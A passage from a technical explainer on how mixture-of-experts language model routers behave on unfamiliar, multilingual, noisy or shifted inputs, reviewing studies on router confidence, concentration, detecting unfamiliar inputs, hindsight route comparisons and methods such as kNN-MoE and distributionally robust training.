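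Zhou, Zheng and colleagues also found that format can matter as much as subject. They compared multiple-choice and free-writing versions of material in the same subject or language. The top neurons overlapped by only 35% on average between the two formats, but by 61% to 67% between two samples in the same format. A committee found with multiple-choice questions may therefore reflect the question format as much as anything the nine domains share, and a model may use many different neurons for a familiar subject in a new format.

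## What does the router do with inputs unlike its training data?

The router's choice of experts is more closely tied to a token's hidden state than to the subject of the text, so its behaviour on an unfamiliar input depends on where that input's hidden states lie in the representation space. Some of this behaviour follows from the router's formula alone.

### What the mathematics predicts

Multiplying a hidden state by a number $\alpha$ multiplies every router logit by $\alpha$. The ratio of two experts' weights then becomes

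$$\frac{g_i}{g_j} = e^{\alpha (s_i - s_j)}$$

so any lead, however small, grows without limit as $\alpha$ does. In the four-expert example from the first section, with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the top expert's softmax weight over all four changes like this:

| Hidden state multiplied by | Top expert's weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

A plain linear gate tends to be most confident about extreme inputs. For example, if a gate works directly on sensor readings and a faulty sensor returns a value a thousand times too large, the gate will put practically all the weight on one expert, even though the training data contained no example like that.

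Transformers largely block this kind of false confidence. The layer formula in the first section left out a normalisation step, which rescales each hidden state before the router uses it. A common form is

$$\hat h = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} h_d^2}}$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the hidden state and $\gamma$ is a learned list of factors, one per entry. Doubling $h$ doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so $\hat h$ stays the same. Its length still varies somewhat, because the factors in $\gamma$ differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found lengths of about 25 to 35 in a model trained with AdamW, and of 12 to 14 in a model with the same architecture trained with Muon.

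With the length nearly fixed, the gap between two experts' scores depends mostly on direction:

$$s_i - s_j = \lVert \hat h \rVert \, \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the hidden state and the difference between the two router rows. Suppose hidden states have 2,048 entries and a familiar token has a cosine of 0.2, which gives a gap of 3. The favoured expert gets about 20 times the weight of the other. A hidden state pointing in a random direction would typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. Its gap would be about 0.33, giving the favoured expert 1.4 times the weight of the other.

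Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that unfamiliar text should behave somewhat like the random direction. Training aligns the router's rows with the main directions in which the hidden states of ordinary text vary, and the hidden states of unfamiliar text may vary in other directions. Their Proposition 1 bounds the difference between two tokens' logits. Setting one of the two hidden states to zero turns it into a bound on a single token's logits:

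$$\lVert W h \rVert \le \lVert W \Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi h \rVert + \lVert W (I - \Pi) h \rVert$$

If $\Pi$ keeps the main directions of the unfamiliar text and the router barely responds to them, $\lVert W\Pi \rVert$ is small, so all the logits are close to zero and the softmax is nearly uniform.

Unfamiliar text could also produce strong router scores instead of flat ones. Its tokens can share a strong direction of their own. Load balancing trains the router to ignore the direction that training tokens share, but not one that was rare in training. If some router rows happen to respond to that rare direction, they push every token towards the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick did not test this possibility, which is an inference from Proposition 2.

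In both cases top-k selection still runs $k$ experts, and with nearly equal scores, tiny differences decide which ones.

### Confidence and concentration are different things

Two questions about unfamiliar input often run together. One is whether the router becomes less confident about each token. The other is whether many unfamiliar tokens go to the same few experts. Researchers usually answer both with entropy:

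$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of the router's weights is 0 when one expert has all the weight and $\log_2 N$ when all $N$ experts have equal weight. The average of the tokens' entropies measures the router's confidence, and the entropy of the tokens' average weights measures how concentrated the routing is over the whole text.

The table shows four invented sets of routes for four tokens, in a layer that has four experts and runs one per token. When the router is confident about a token, it gives the top expert a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.03 each. When it is unconfident, it gives the top expert 0.28 and the others 0.24 each.

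| Routes | Experts chosen by the four tokens | Confidence | Busiest expert's share | Average entropy per token | Entropy of the averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, spread out | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.91 | 25% | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| Confident, concentrated | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Unconfident, spread out | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.28 | 25% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Unconfident, concentrated | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.28 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

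Confidence and the busiest expert's share of tokens vary independently, so measuring one reveals little about the other. Entropy misses the concentration in the bottom row, where expert 1 receives every token but wins each time by such a small margin that both entropies are practically at their maximum. Detecting the concentration requires counting which experts actually ran.

The entropy of the weights averaged over a text is never lower than the average entropy per token. If it is low, a few experts hold most of the weight and the router is fairly confident about typical tokens.

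### Scrambled and noisy text

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested their prediction on 16 sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They shuffled or reversed the tokens of each sequence, then measured the router's confidence at each layer as the largest softmax weight, averaged over tokens. Confidence was lower on the shuffled and reversed sequences than on the originals. $\lVert W\Pi \rVert$ was also lower for reversed text, as they expected from the alignment argument.

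Scrambling is a very artificial shift because it keeps exactly the same tokens, adding no new vocabulary, subject or script, and removes only the context that makes sense of each word. Real unfamiliar text nearly always has odd words in a sensible order instead. The test also measured only confidence, so it doesn't show whether the scrambled tokens were concentrated on fewer experts.

Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, added random noise to the inputs of ten mixture-of-experts layers, picked because their routing was especially fragile, and compared the experts selected with and without the noise. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the two sets.

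| Noise level | Granite 3B (8 of 40 experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE (4 of 60) | DeepSeekMoE 16B (6 of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| 0.002 | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.918 |
| 0.005 | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.712 |
| 0.010 | 0.422 | 0.532 | 0.624 |

At the highest noise level, Granite kept fewer than five of its eight experts for a typical token. Most of the change came between noise levels of 0.002 and 0.005, which is consistent with many experts being close to the cutoff. But random noise doesn't push many tokens in a shared direction, so this test doesn't measure how routes change with a new subject. A changed route is also not necessarily worse.

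### Languages as a natural shift

Languages make a better test, because a model trained mostly on English has usually had some training on Hindi or Swahili, just much less.

Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, studied OLMoE, which was trained on roughly 5 trillion predominantly English tokens. They ran 500 documents in each language through the model, averaged the router's full softmax weights over each language, and computed the entropy of the averages at every layer. The entropy was markedly lower for the other languages than for English, particularly in the middle and later layers. In the last layer, the other languages were routed similarly to one another but very differently from English. OLMoE apparently sent nearly all non-English text through the same narrow set of experts.

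*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports the entropy of each token's routing weights, which measures the router's confidence. In OLMoE, this entropy fell from layer to layer for every language, but much faster for the non-English ones. The other models' curves were quite different in detail but followed the same broad trend. OLMoE's routing of non-English text therefore resembles the "confident, concentrated" row of the invented table. Shuffling English text, by contrast, made the router less confident.

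The two results are compatible if the router's confidence depends on whether it learned during training to send that kind of text to particular experts. It could learn this for Finnish, because even a small fraction of 5 trillion tokens is a lot of text, but not for shuffled English. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* similarly proposes that a small group of experts in the final layers specialises in generating non-English text, while English draws on a broader pool. On this reading, the language results show how the router handles rare inputs, and a language that was truly absent from training might behave more like the shuffled text.

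Surface form also matters. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, after further training on several languages, pairs of languages that shared more tokens took more similar routes in a late layer (the rank correlation between token overlap and routing divergence was −0.56). Token overlap predicted routing better than measures of shared grammar, sound, ancestry or geography did. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and took similar routes, while English and Dutch, both Germanic, share about 9% and took different ones.

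The concentration seems to come from the training mix, because further training on an even mix of languages reduced it. Khandelwal and colleagues trained OLMoE on another 35 billion tokens, less than 1% of its original training, with documents drawn equally from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. Routing entropy for the non-English languages rose towards the level of English without quite reaching it, and the model's predictions in those languages improved substantially. The languages came to use more experts in common, and clear differences between them grew mainly in the final layers. The researchers had expected the experts to divide up by language.

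Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had more multilingual training. They used a reading test with the same content in ten languages, so that the language changed but the subject didn't. Routes in different languages were most alike in the middle layers and diverged in the early and late ones. They also tended to be more similar between languages from the same family or with similar scripts.

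Chen and colleagues also counted "exclusive" experts, those used mostly for a single language. English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most. German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic had very few. Swahili and Bengali, the two languages with the least training data, relied on exclusive experts more than those six did, yet the model performed worse in them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the six languages benefit from experts they share with English and Chinese, and that Swahili and Bengali have weaker access to these shared experts.

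To test whether the exclusive experts mattered, the researchers blocked those experts for one language at a time, so the router had to use its next-ranked experts. The table shows the percentage of translated school maths problems that the model solved.

| Language | Nothing blocked | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
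| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

The number of blocked experts only partly explains the losses, since English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts and lost little. The next-ranked experts were nearly as good as the blocked ones in English but close to useless in Swahili. Blocking one language's exclusive experts had little effect on the other languages. In one Chinese example, blocking experts in early layers made the model misinterpret the question, and blocking them in late layers made it mix languages in its answer.

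The router had found the few experts that could process Swahili, which is fairly good evidence that a router can handle a rare kind of input sensibly. But when those experts were blocked, almost no others could take their place.

### Balancing biases and a new mix of inputs

A new mix of inputs can also unbalance the load across experts. Developers normally freeze the balancing biases when training ends, so the biases remain suited to the mix of text in the training data.

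A hypothetical layer that sends each token to one of two experts shows what can go wrong. Three quarters of the training tokens are prose, and for these, expert 1's router score minus expert 2's is spread evenly between 0 and 1.2. The rest are code, for which the difference is spread evenly between −1 and 0.2. Adding a bias of 0.4 to expert 2's score sends exactly half the training tokens to each expert.

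| Text | Share going to expert 2 without the bias | Share going to expert 2 with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 21% | 50% |
| Prose only | 0% | 33% |
| Code only | 83% | 100% |

For a user who sends only code, the frozen bias makes the load less even and diverts a sixth of the tokens from the expert that the router scored higher, with no benefit.

There seem to be no published measurements of load or quality when the input mix changes and the biases stay frozen, so the size of this effect in real models is an open question. It could be large in some layers, since the bias in Kimi K3 overrode the router's top choice for most tokens in several layers. The closest observation comes from OpenMoE, which dropped many tokens on multilingual text and chat instructions, but it capped each expert's tokens instead of using a bias. A balancing loss has a milder version of the same problem,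 because it fits the router matrix to the training mix, and that matrix is also frozen. Developers could keep adjusting the biases while a model is in use, but a user's answer would then depend partly on what other people had recently asked.

The mix of inputs can also change within a single text. Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, built a toy task with four experts in which the kind of input switches partway through a sequence. Just before the switch, the gate has to favour the expert suited to the next kind. A standard gate gave that expert an average weight of only 0.006 over five runs. Adding a memory of earlier inputs and a small network that predicts the next input raised the weight to 0.748.

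The standard gate was bound to fail on this task because its current input contains no sign of the switch. Memory probably helped so much because the switch always came at the same point, so the gate could effectively count steps. A router in a transformer already has some memory, because attention mixes earlier tokens into the hidden state. The result shows that a gate can assign very high probability to the wrong expert, but it is weak evidence about language models.

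### Routing when a shortcut stops working

*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) studies a subtler kind of shift, in which the text looks familiar but a pattern that held in training no longer does. MNLI is a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and pairs that share many words are usually labelled as following. A model can learn to rely on shared words instead of comparing meanings. HANS is a test set built so that this shortcut often gives the wrong answer.

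Honda and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model, with one mixture layer at the end. All 10 or 15 experts ran, each predicted a label, and a router weighted the predictions. A penalty in training pushed the router to give different inputs different weights. They also used this penalty to measure how alike the routing weights are across a batch of inputs. The penalty is near 0 when inputs go to different experts and 1 when one expert has all the weight for every input.

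| Task and shifted test set | Similarity of weights, familiar data | Similarity of weights, shifted data | Accuracy with the router's weights | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy with the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (HANS) | 0.017 | 0.633 | 59.4% | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| Paraphrase detection (PAWS) | 0.003 | 0.329 | 34.9% | 47.0% | 55.7% |
| Fact-checking (FEVER Symmetric, version 1) | 0.136 | 0.082 | 58.9% | 62.2% | 61.8% |

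On HANS and PAWS, the router sent inputs to the same experts when it should have sent them to different ones. Its weights on HANS must also have been sharply peaked, because flat, identical weights over ten experts would score only about 0.2 on this measure, and the score on HANS was 0.633.

Giving every expert an equal vote was more accurate than using the router's learned weights on all three shifted sets. The cautious rule scores each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it, then picks the label with the highest score. It did best on HANS and PAWS, where a confident but wrong expert could lower accuracy the most.

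Both changes reduce performance on familiar data. For example, the cautious rule lowered accuracy on ordinary paraphrase questions from 91.4% to 83.8%. Results on the shifted data also varied a lot over five runs, with standard deviations of about 5 points on HANS and 9 on PAWS. The learned weights still helped on data like the training set, but they hurt when the shortcut they relied on failed.

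The similarity score is not a general sign of unfamiliarity. HANS pairs all have high word overlap, so a router that sorts inputs by word overlap should send them all to the same place. A batch of ordinary questions of one kind might score high too. On the fact-checking sets, the score moved in the opposite direction. Honda and colleagues think this is because the shortcuts there depend on particular phrases, such as "did not", which the final layer of BERT represents poorly.

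### Can the router flag unfamiliar input?

If routing weights change on unfamiliar input, a developer might use them as a warning signal with almost no extra computation. Studies usually judge such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

Li and Wicker fine-tuned three models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tried to distinguish those questions from four other sets. The simplest signal was the entropy of the routing weights at the final token, averaged over the ten layers they studied. This signal's average score was 0.652 for Granite, 0.677 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.637 for DeepSeekMoE. All three are above 0.5, so the router was generally less confident on questions from the other sets, as it was on scrambled text.

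Their own method adds a small network that outputs a whole distribution over logits instead of one set. The distribution has a mean, which is the original logits plus a correction $\Delta\mu$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how uncertain the logits are and how they vary together. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left( \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2 - N - \log \lvert \Sigma \rvert \right)$$

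which is zero when the correction is zero and each logit varies independently with variance 1. The network therefore learns to shrink the variance where noisy routing would spoil its answers on the training questions, and has no such pressure elsewhere. The warning score is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, the total variance.

The average AUROC rose to 0.749, 0.773 and 0.733. Li and Wicker describe the improvement as 12%, though those averages imply a relative gain of about 15% over the plain router, or roughly 0.10 in absolute terms. The size of the gain depended heavily on the kind of shift, as the results for Granite show:

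| Unfamiliar questions | Entropy of the plain router | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 0.612 | 0.609 |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Medicine (MedMCQA) | 0.679 | 0.844 |
| Law (from MMLU) | 0.683 | 0.834 |

The signal is much better for medicine and law but no better for easy science questions, which are arguably familiar. A version of the method that needs less compute learns a temperature for each token, which makes the weights flatter or sharper. The entropy of the adjusted weights did almost as well (0.743 for Granite), but the temperature alone was close to guessing (0.509).

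The pre-training data for all of these models probably included plenty of medical and legal text. The study therefore tests inputs that differ from a small fine-tuning set, which are easier to find than inputs that differ from all of a model's training data. It also compared router signals only with each other, so it can't show whether they beat a simple check on the model's final answer.

Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, did make that comparison, for small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters, with 16 of them acting as experts on top of a dense model. Scoring inputs by the model's largest output probability gave an AUROC of 0.640, and the entropy of the routing weights gave 0.651. Combining that entropy with a measure of how much the chosen experts' outputs disagree gave 0.668. (The same signals also determine how many experts run for each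 token.)

These gains are small, and the test favours routing entropy. Saliencro and colleagues describe their shifted questions as a "harder-and-flatter" version of the familiar ones, so their definition of the shift includes flat routing. Four separately trained baselines also score exactly 0.640, a surprising coincidence. The result gives little reason to prefer routing entropy over ordinary output confidence.

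In a tougher comparison, Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on photographs of house numbers, objects from other categories and random noise. One classifier had a gate that weighted five small experts, and its warning score was one minus the largest gate weight. The scores it was compared with came from an ordinary classifier without a gate.

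| Warning score | House numbers | Other objects | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weights | 0.721 | 0.644 | 0.749 | 0.705 |
| Largest class probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Energy (from the raw class scores) | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |

The gate was clearly the worst of these at recognising unfamiliar inputs, even images of pure noise. It divides inputs among experts, so it needs to represent only the differences that matter for that division. An image unlike anything in the training set can still fall firmly on one side of the boundary between experts. This gate chose among five experts in a small image model, whereas the routers of a language model make a separate choice among dozens of experts at every layer, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

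A router's softmax also discards the overall level of its logits, as the first section showed by subtracting 7 from every logit. The energy score in the table, which is based on $\log \sum_j e^{s_j}$ over the class scores, does depend on their overall level. In models trained with a z-loss, the same quantity computed over router logits should be near zero on familiar text, because the loss pushes it there. A value far from zero might therefore be a better sign of unfamiliar input than flat weights are, but none of these studies tested this.

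The multilingual results point to a more basic problem with using low router confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. In OLMoE's later layers, routing weights were sharper for other languages than for English, so a detector that flags flat weights would score Hindi as more familiar than English. Its AUROC for separating the two could fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A detector that flags unusually concentrated routing would catch this case and would also have caught HANS, but it would need a whole batch of inputs and a record of how the router distributes familiar text across experts.

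## How good are the router's choices on hard or unfamiliar tokens?

Methods such as Li and Wicker's variational routing can show that a router is uncertain, but an uncertain router may still pick the best experts. To check its choices, researchers have to run other experts on the same token and compare the predictions. Yoon and colleagues did this for Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, mostly on difficult mathematics.

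### Thirty-three routes for one token

They began with text that they could check. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and they kept one with a correct final answer. The main test used 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of school competition questions. For each token of a solution, at one layer, the test has four steps:

1. Take the 32 experts with the highest router scores for that token.
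2. Add random noise to the 32 scores and select the top $k$ as usual. Doing this 32 times gives 32 alternative routes, each with the same computing cost as the standard one.
3. Run the layer with each of the 33 routes in turn, recomputing the mixing weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
4. Record the probability that the model then gives to the token that actually came next in the solution.

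With the noise, an expert outranks another whose score is higher by 1 about 27% of the time. The alternative routes are therefore small variations on the standard route when the scores are well separated, but can differ from it a lot when the scores are nearly equal.

Yoon and colleagues sorted the tokens by their average probability over the 32 alternatives. They called a token confident if the average was above 0.9, fragile if it was 0.5 or less, and ambiguous in between. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

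| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token, standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the next token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

On confident tokens, almost any route predicts the next token, so the choice barely matters. On fragile tokens, the best last-layer route gave the next token 20.4 points more probability than the standard one. The gap was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first and 12.8 in the middle one. Yoon and colleagues think this makes sense because no later router can make up for an error in the last layer. The last-layer gap was similar on two other mathematics competitions, AIME (19.4 points) and HMMT (19.0), and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains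 graduate-level science questions (21.2).

The other three models showed the same pattern in their last layers, to varying degrees. The table covers only fragile tokens, again from MATH problems.

| Model | Share of tokens | Standard route is best | Standard route is in the top ten | Probability, standard route | Probability, best route | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |
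| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 |
| OLMoE | 14.8% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router matches the best routes well on confident tokens but is "uninformative" on fragile ones. They attribute this to training, which gives the router no gradient about how well the experts it didn't choose would have done.

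### What hindsight adds

The best of the 33 routes can be identified only after the next token is known, and picking it that way produces a gap between it and the standard route even if the router made no mistakes. If all 33 routes were equally good, the standard one would come first by chance 1 time in 33, or 3%. Suppose each route's probability for the next token is a random draw from the same normal distribution. The highest of 33 draws is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 10 points would give a gap of about 21 points, roughly what Yoon and colleagues found.

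The route that looks best in hindsight need not be a better route. Suppose a sentence can continue with "so" or "thus" with equal probability, and the standard route gives each word 50%. One alternative route gives them 70% and 30%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. Whichever word the solution uses, one of the alternatives will have given it 70% and will look 20 percentage points better than the standard route. But over many such sentences, the standard route has the lowest average loss, at 0.69 against 0.78 for either alternative.

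The study's design makes such cases likely, because the models wrote the solutions themselves with their standard routes. Each token was sampled from the probabilities those routes produced, and no other probabilities fixed in advance can have a lower expected loss on text sampled that way (Gibbs' inequality). If the researchers had kept every solution and sampled directly from these probabilities, the standard route would have been the best advance guess for every token, and the test could still have shown a large gap. They kept only correct solutions, and sampling settings often favour likely tokens, so there is some room for other routes to be better, but the gap doesn't measure how much.

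The ranks also suggest that "uninformative" is too strong a word. In three of the four models, the standard route ranked in the top ten more often than the 30% expected by chance. It ranked first less often than the 3% expected by chance in three of the models, but this may be because the alternatives are noisy variations on the standard route, and a route at the centre of the group will seldom be the best or the worst.

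On fragile tokens in OLMoE, the router clearly does better than a typical alternative. The standard route gave the next token a probability of 57.3%, while the alternatives gave it at most 50% on average, which is the cutoff for counting a token as fragile.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the next token was itself a lucky draw. They also changed one layer at a time, so it is unclear whether the gains from several layers would add up or cancel.

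### Teaching the router the better routes

A stronger test is whether a router can find better routes without seeing the next token. For this, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which holds about 0.001% of the weights.

They used about 2,200 correct solutions per model, again to MATH problems, and trained only on tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 90%. For each one, they sampled alternative routes as before and compared the best of them, $r^+$, with the route the router currently chose, $r^-$. If $r^+$ had a lower loss, they trained on

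$$\ell = -\Delta \,\log \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r^+)}{\pi_0(r^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r^-)}{\pi_0(r^-)}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in loss between the two routes, $\pi(r)$ is the product of the router's softmax weights for the experts in route $r$, $\pi_0$ is the same product under the original router, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The weights of experts that appear in both routes cancel out, so training raises the scores of experts that only the better route uses and lowers the scores of those that only the current route uses. After training, the model uses ordinary top-k routing.

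They measured success by pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem is correct. Each model made 160 attempts at each of 60 AIME and 30 HMMT problems. With $c$ correct attempts, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \binom{160-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{160}{K}$$

so a problem that a model solves in 40 of its 160 attempts has a pass@4 of 0.69. The retrained models did slightly better than the originals at most values of $K$ on both competitions. For part of the range, the 95% confidence bands didn't overlap. Yoon and colleagues describe this as a minimal check that better routes exist within a router's reach, and they don't propose it as a practical method.

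The update recovered very little of the hindsight gap. When the retrained router was run over solutions that the original model had written, the average probability of the next token, with each group weighted by its share, rose from about 89.6% to 89.8%. The best of the 33 routes would have added 3.9 points, so the new router captured a few percent of that gain. Even a small rise means something, because the original router has an advantage on its own text. On fragile tokens, the standard route came first 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, but its average probability fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, partly because a slightly different set of tokens now counted as fragile.

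Training on a model's own correct solutions can improve the model on its own, so the improvement in pass@K may not come from correcting misrouting. The study does not compare its method with ordinary training of the same router on the same solutions. The confidence bands account for the randomness of the 160 attempts, but not for the choice of 90 problems or the use of a single training run.

*Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) offers another possible explanation. It divides the chosen experts into a few with high router scores and a tail with low scores. When the model ran fewer experts, the accuracy of its single most likely answer stayed about the same, but its success rate over several attempts clearly fell. Choosing the tail experts partly at random raised that rate. Changes near the cutoff may therefore affect the variety of a model's attempts more than the quality of any one attempt.

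### Borrowing routes from similar cases

Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing by Analogy* that a router trained once and then frozen becomes unreliable when inputs differ from its training data. Their method, kNN-MoE, keeps the original router and adds a memory of routes for similar tokens. To build the memory, the model processes a reference set of questions with known answers. At every layer, the memory stores each token's hidden state and its router scores, adjusted by one step of gradient descent to make the correct next token more likely.

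When the model is in use, the method looks up the stored hidden state nearest to the current one and blends the two sets of scores:

$$s_{\text{final}} = (1-\lambda)\, s + \lambda\, s_{\text{mem}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from near 0 for a distant match to 1 for an identical one. Suppose the router scores two experts at 1.0 and 0.8, and the nearest case in memory has scores of 0.6 and 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the blended scores are 0.64 and 1.16, so the second expert now ranks first. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 0.96 and 0.84, so the first expert still ranks first.

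Lyu and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU, SuperGPQA (questions from many graduate subjects), two medical exams (USMLE and MedMCQA) and MBPP (short programming tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all the questions pooled, about half of which come from SuperGPQA.

| Model | Frozen router | kNN-MoE | Fine-tuning the router only | Fine-tuning with adapters | Five similar examples in the prompt |
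|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.8 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 27.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.3 | 43.9 | 40.1 | 43.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 |

kNN-MoE's gains over the frozen router are statistically significant but small, at 0.6 to 0.7 points. It roughly matched fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on all linear layers for two models, but did clearly worse for Qwen3. It was quicker to prepare (0.46 hours against 1.34 for OLMoE with 1,000 reference examples), and a compressed version of its memory slowed the model by less than 4%.

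Fine-tuning only the router on the same data made all three models worse on average. Lyu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on small reference sets.

The kNN-MoE paper's evidence that routing is brittle under shift is that its method helped most on text the original model predicted poorly. The paper treats high perplexity as a sign that an input is far from the router's training data. For OLMoE, it splits each benchmark into thirds by perplexity. In the least predictable third, accuracy rose by 6.3 points on USMLE, 6.2 on GPQA, 6.0 on MedMCQA, 2.1 on MMLU and 0.2 on SuperGPQA. In the most predictable third, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.6.

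High perplexity can also mean that a question is difficult, and the gains are weaker evidence than they seem. GPQA has 198 test questions, so a gain of 6.2 points on one third of them is about four questions. OLMoE was also close to guessing on some of these tests (27.3% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%), which left a lot of room for any useful information to help.

kNN-MoE's reference questions come from the same benchmarks as the test questions. For example, its memory for MedMCQA holds 1,000 MedMCQA training questions with their answers. The frozen router had no such data, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better routing from the benefit of extra labelled examples. On MedMCQA, Qwen3's accuracy was 62.5% with the frozen router, and every method that used the examples raised it by about the same amount, to 66.7% with kNN-MoE, 66.6% with adapters, 66.6% with examples in the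 prompt and 66.0% with router-only fine-tuning. The extra data seems to explain nearly all of the gain there.

It is also unclear how much the adjusted scores contribute. The gradient step uses a learning rate of 0.02, so a score moves by 0.1 only if its gradient is 5. The memory may therefore hold little more than the frozen router's own scores for similar tokens. Taking 3 or 10 steps instead of 1 made almost no difference. Lyu and colleagues did not test a memory with unadjusted scores, which would have shown whether the adjustment matters.

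A fairer test of shift would build the memory from one field and use it on another. kNN-MoE would probably do little there, because $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when the memory has nothing similar, leaving the choice to the frozen router. Lyu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its need for similar labelled data, which may restrict it under severe shift.

### Preparing the experts for bad routes

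If routers will sometimes choose badly, developers could also train the lower-ranked experts to cope. This is the aim of DRMoET, which Teng, Li and Wen (2026) introduce in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*. It adapts distributionally robust optimisation, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group in the data instead of the average loss. Here the groups are the experts in each layer:

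$$\min_\theta \sum_{l} \max_i R_{l,i}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $R_{l,i}$ is the loss attributed to expert $i$ in layer $l$. To estimate it on a batch of $T$ tokens, they multiply each token's loss $L_t$ by the expert's routing weight and by the size of its output:

$$\ell_{l,i} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t:\, i \in S_t} g_{t,i}\, \lVert E_i(h_t) \rVert\, L_t$$

Training replaces the hard maximum with weights $\mu$ that favour experts with a high loss:

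$$\mu_l \leftarrow \text{softmax}(\mu_l + \eta\, \hat\ell_l), \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \sum_l \sum_i \mu_{l,i}\, \ell_{l,i}$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is a running average of the attributed losses, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights respond. The method runs no extra experts, so an expert still learns nothing from a token it wasn't chosen for.

Teng and colleagues trained models from scratch at two sizes. With the best setting of $\eta$ at each size, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 54.0% to 55.2% with 746 million total parameters and from 66.3% to 67.7% with 10.3 billion. They trained only one model per setting, so the study gives no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. In the smaller model, all four settings of $\eta$ beat ordinary training, which is some reassurance that the gain there is real.

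In the forced-misrouting test, Teng and colleagues replaced each token's top-ranked experts with the same number from the middle of the ranking and measured the loss on text from six domains.

| Training | Loss with normal routes | Loss with middle-ranked experts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| Robust | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

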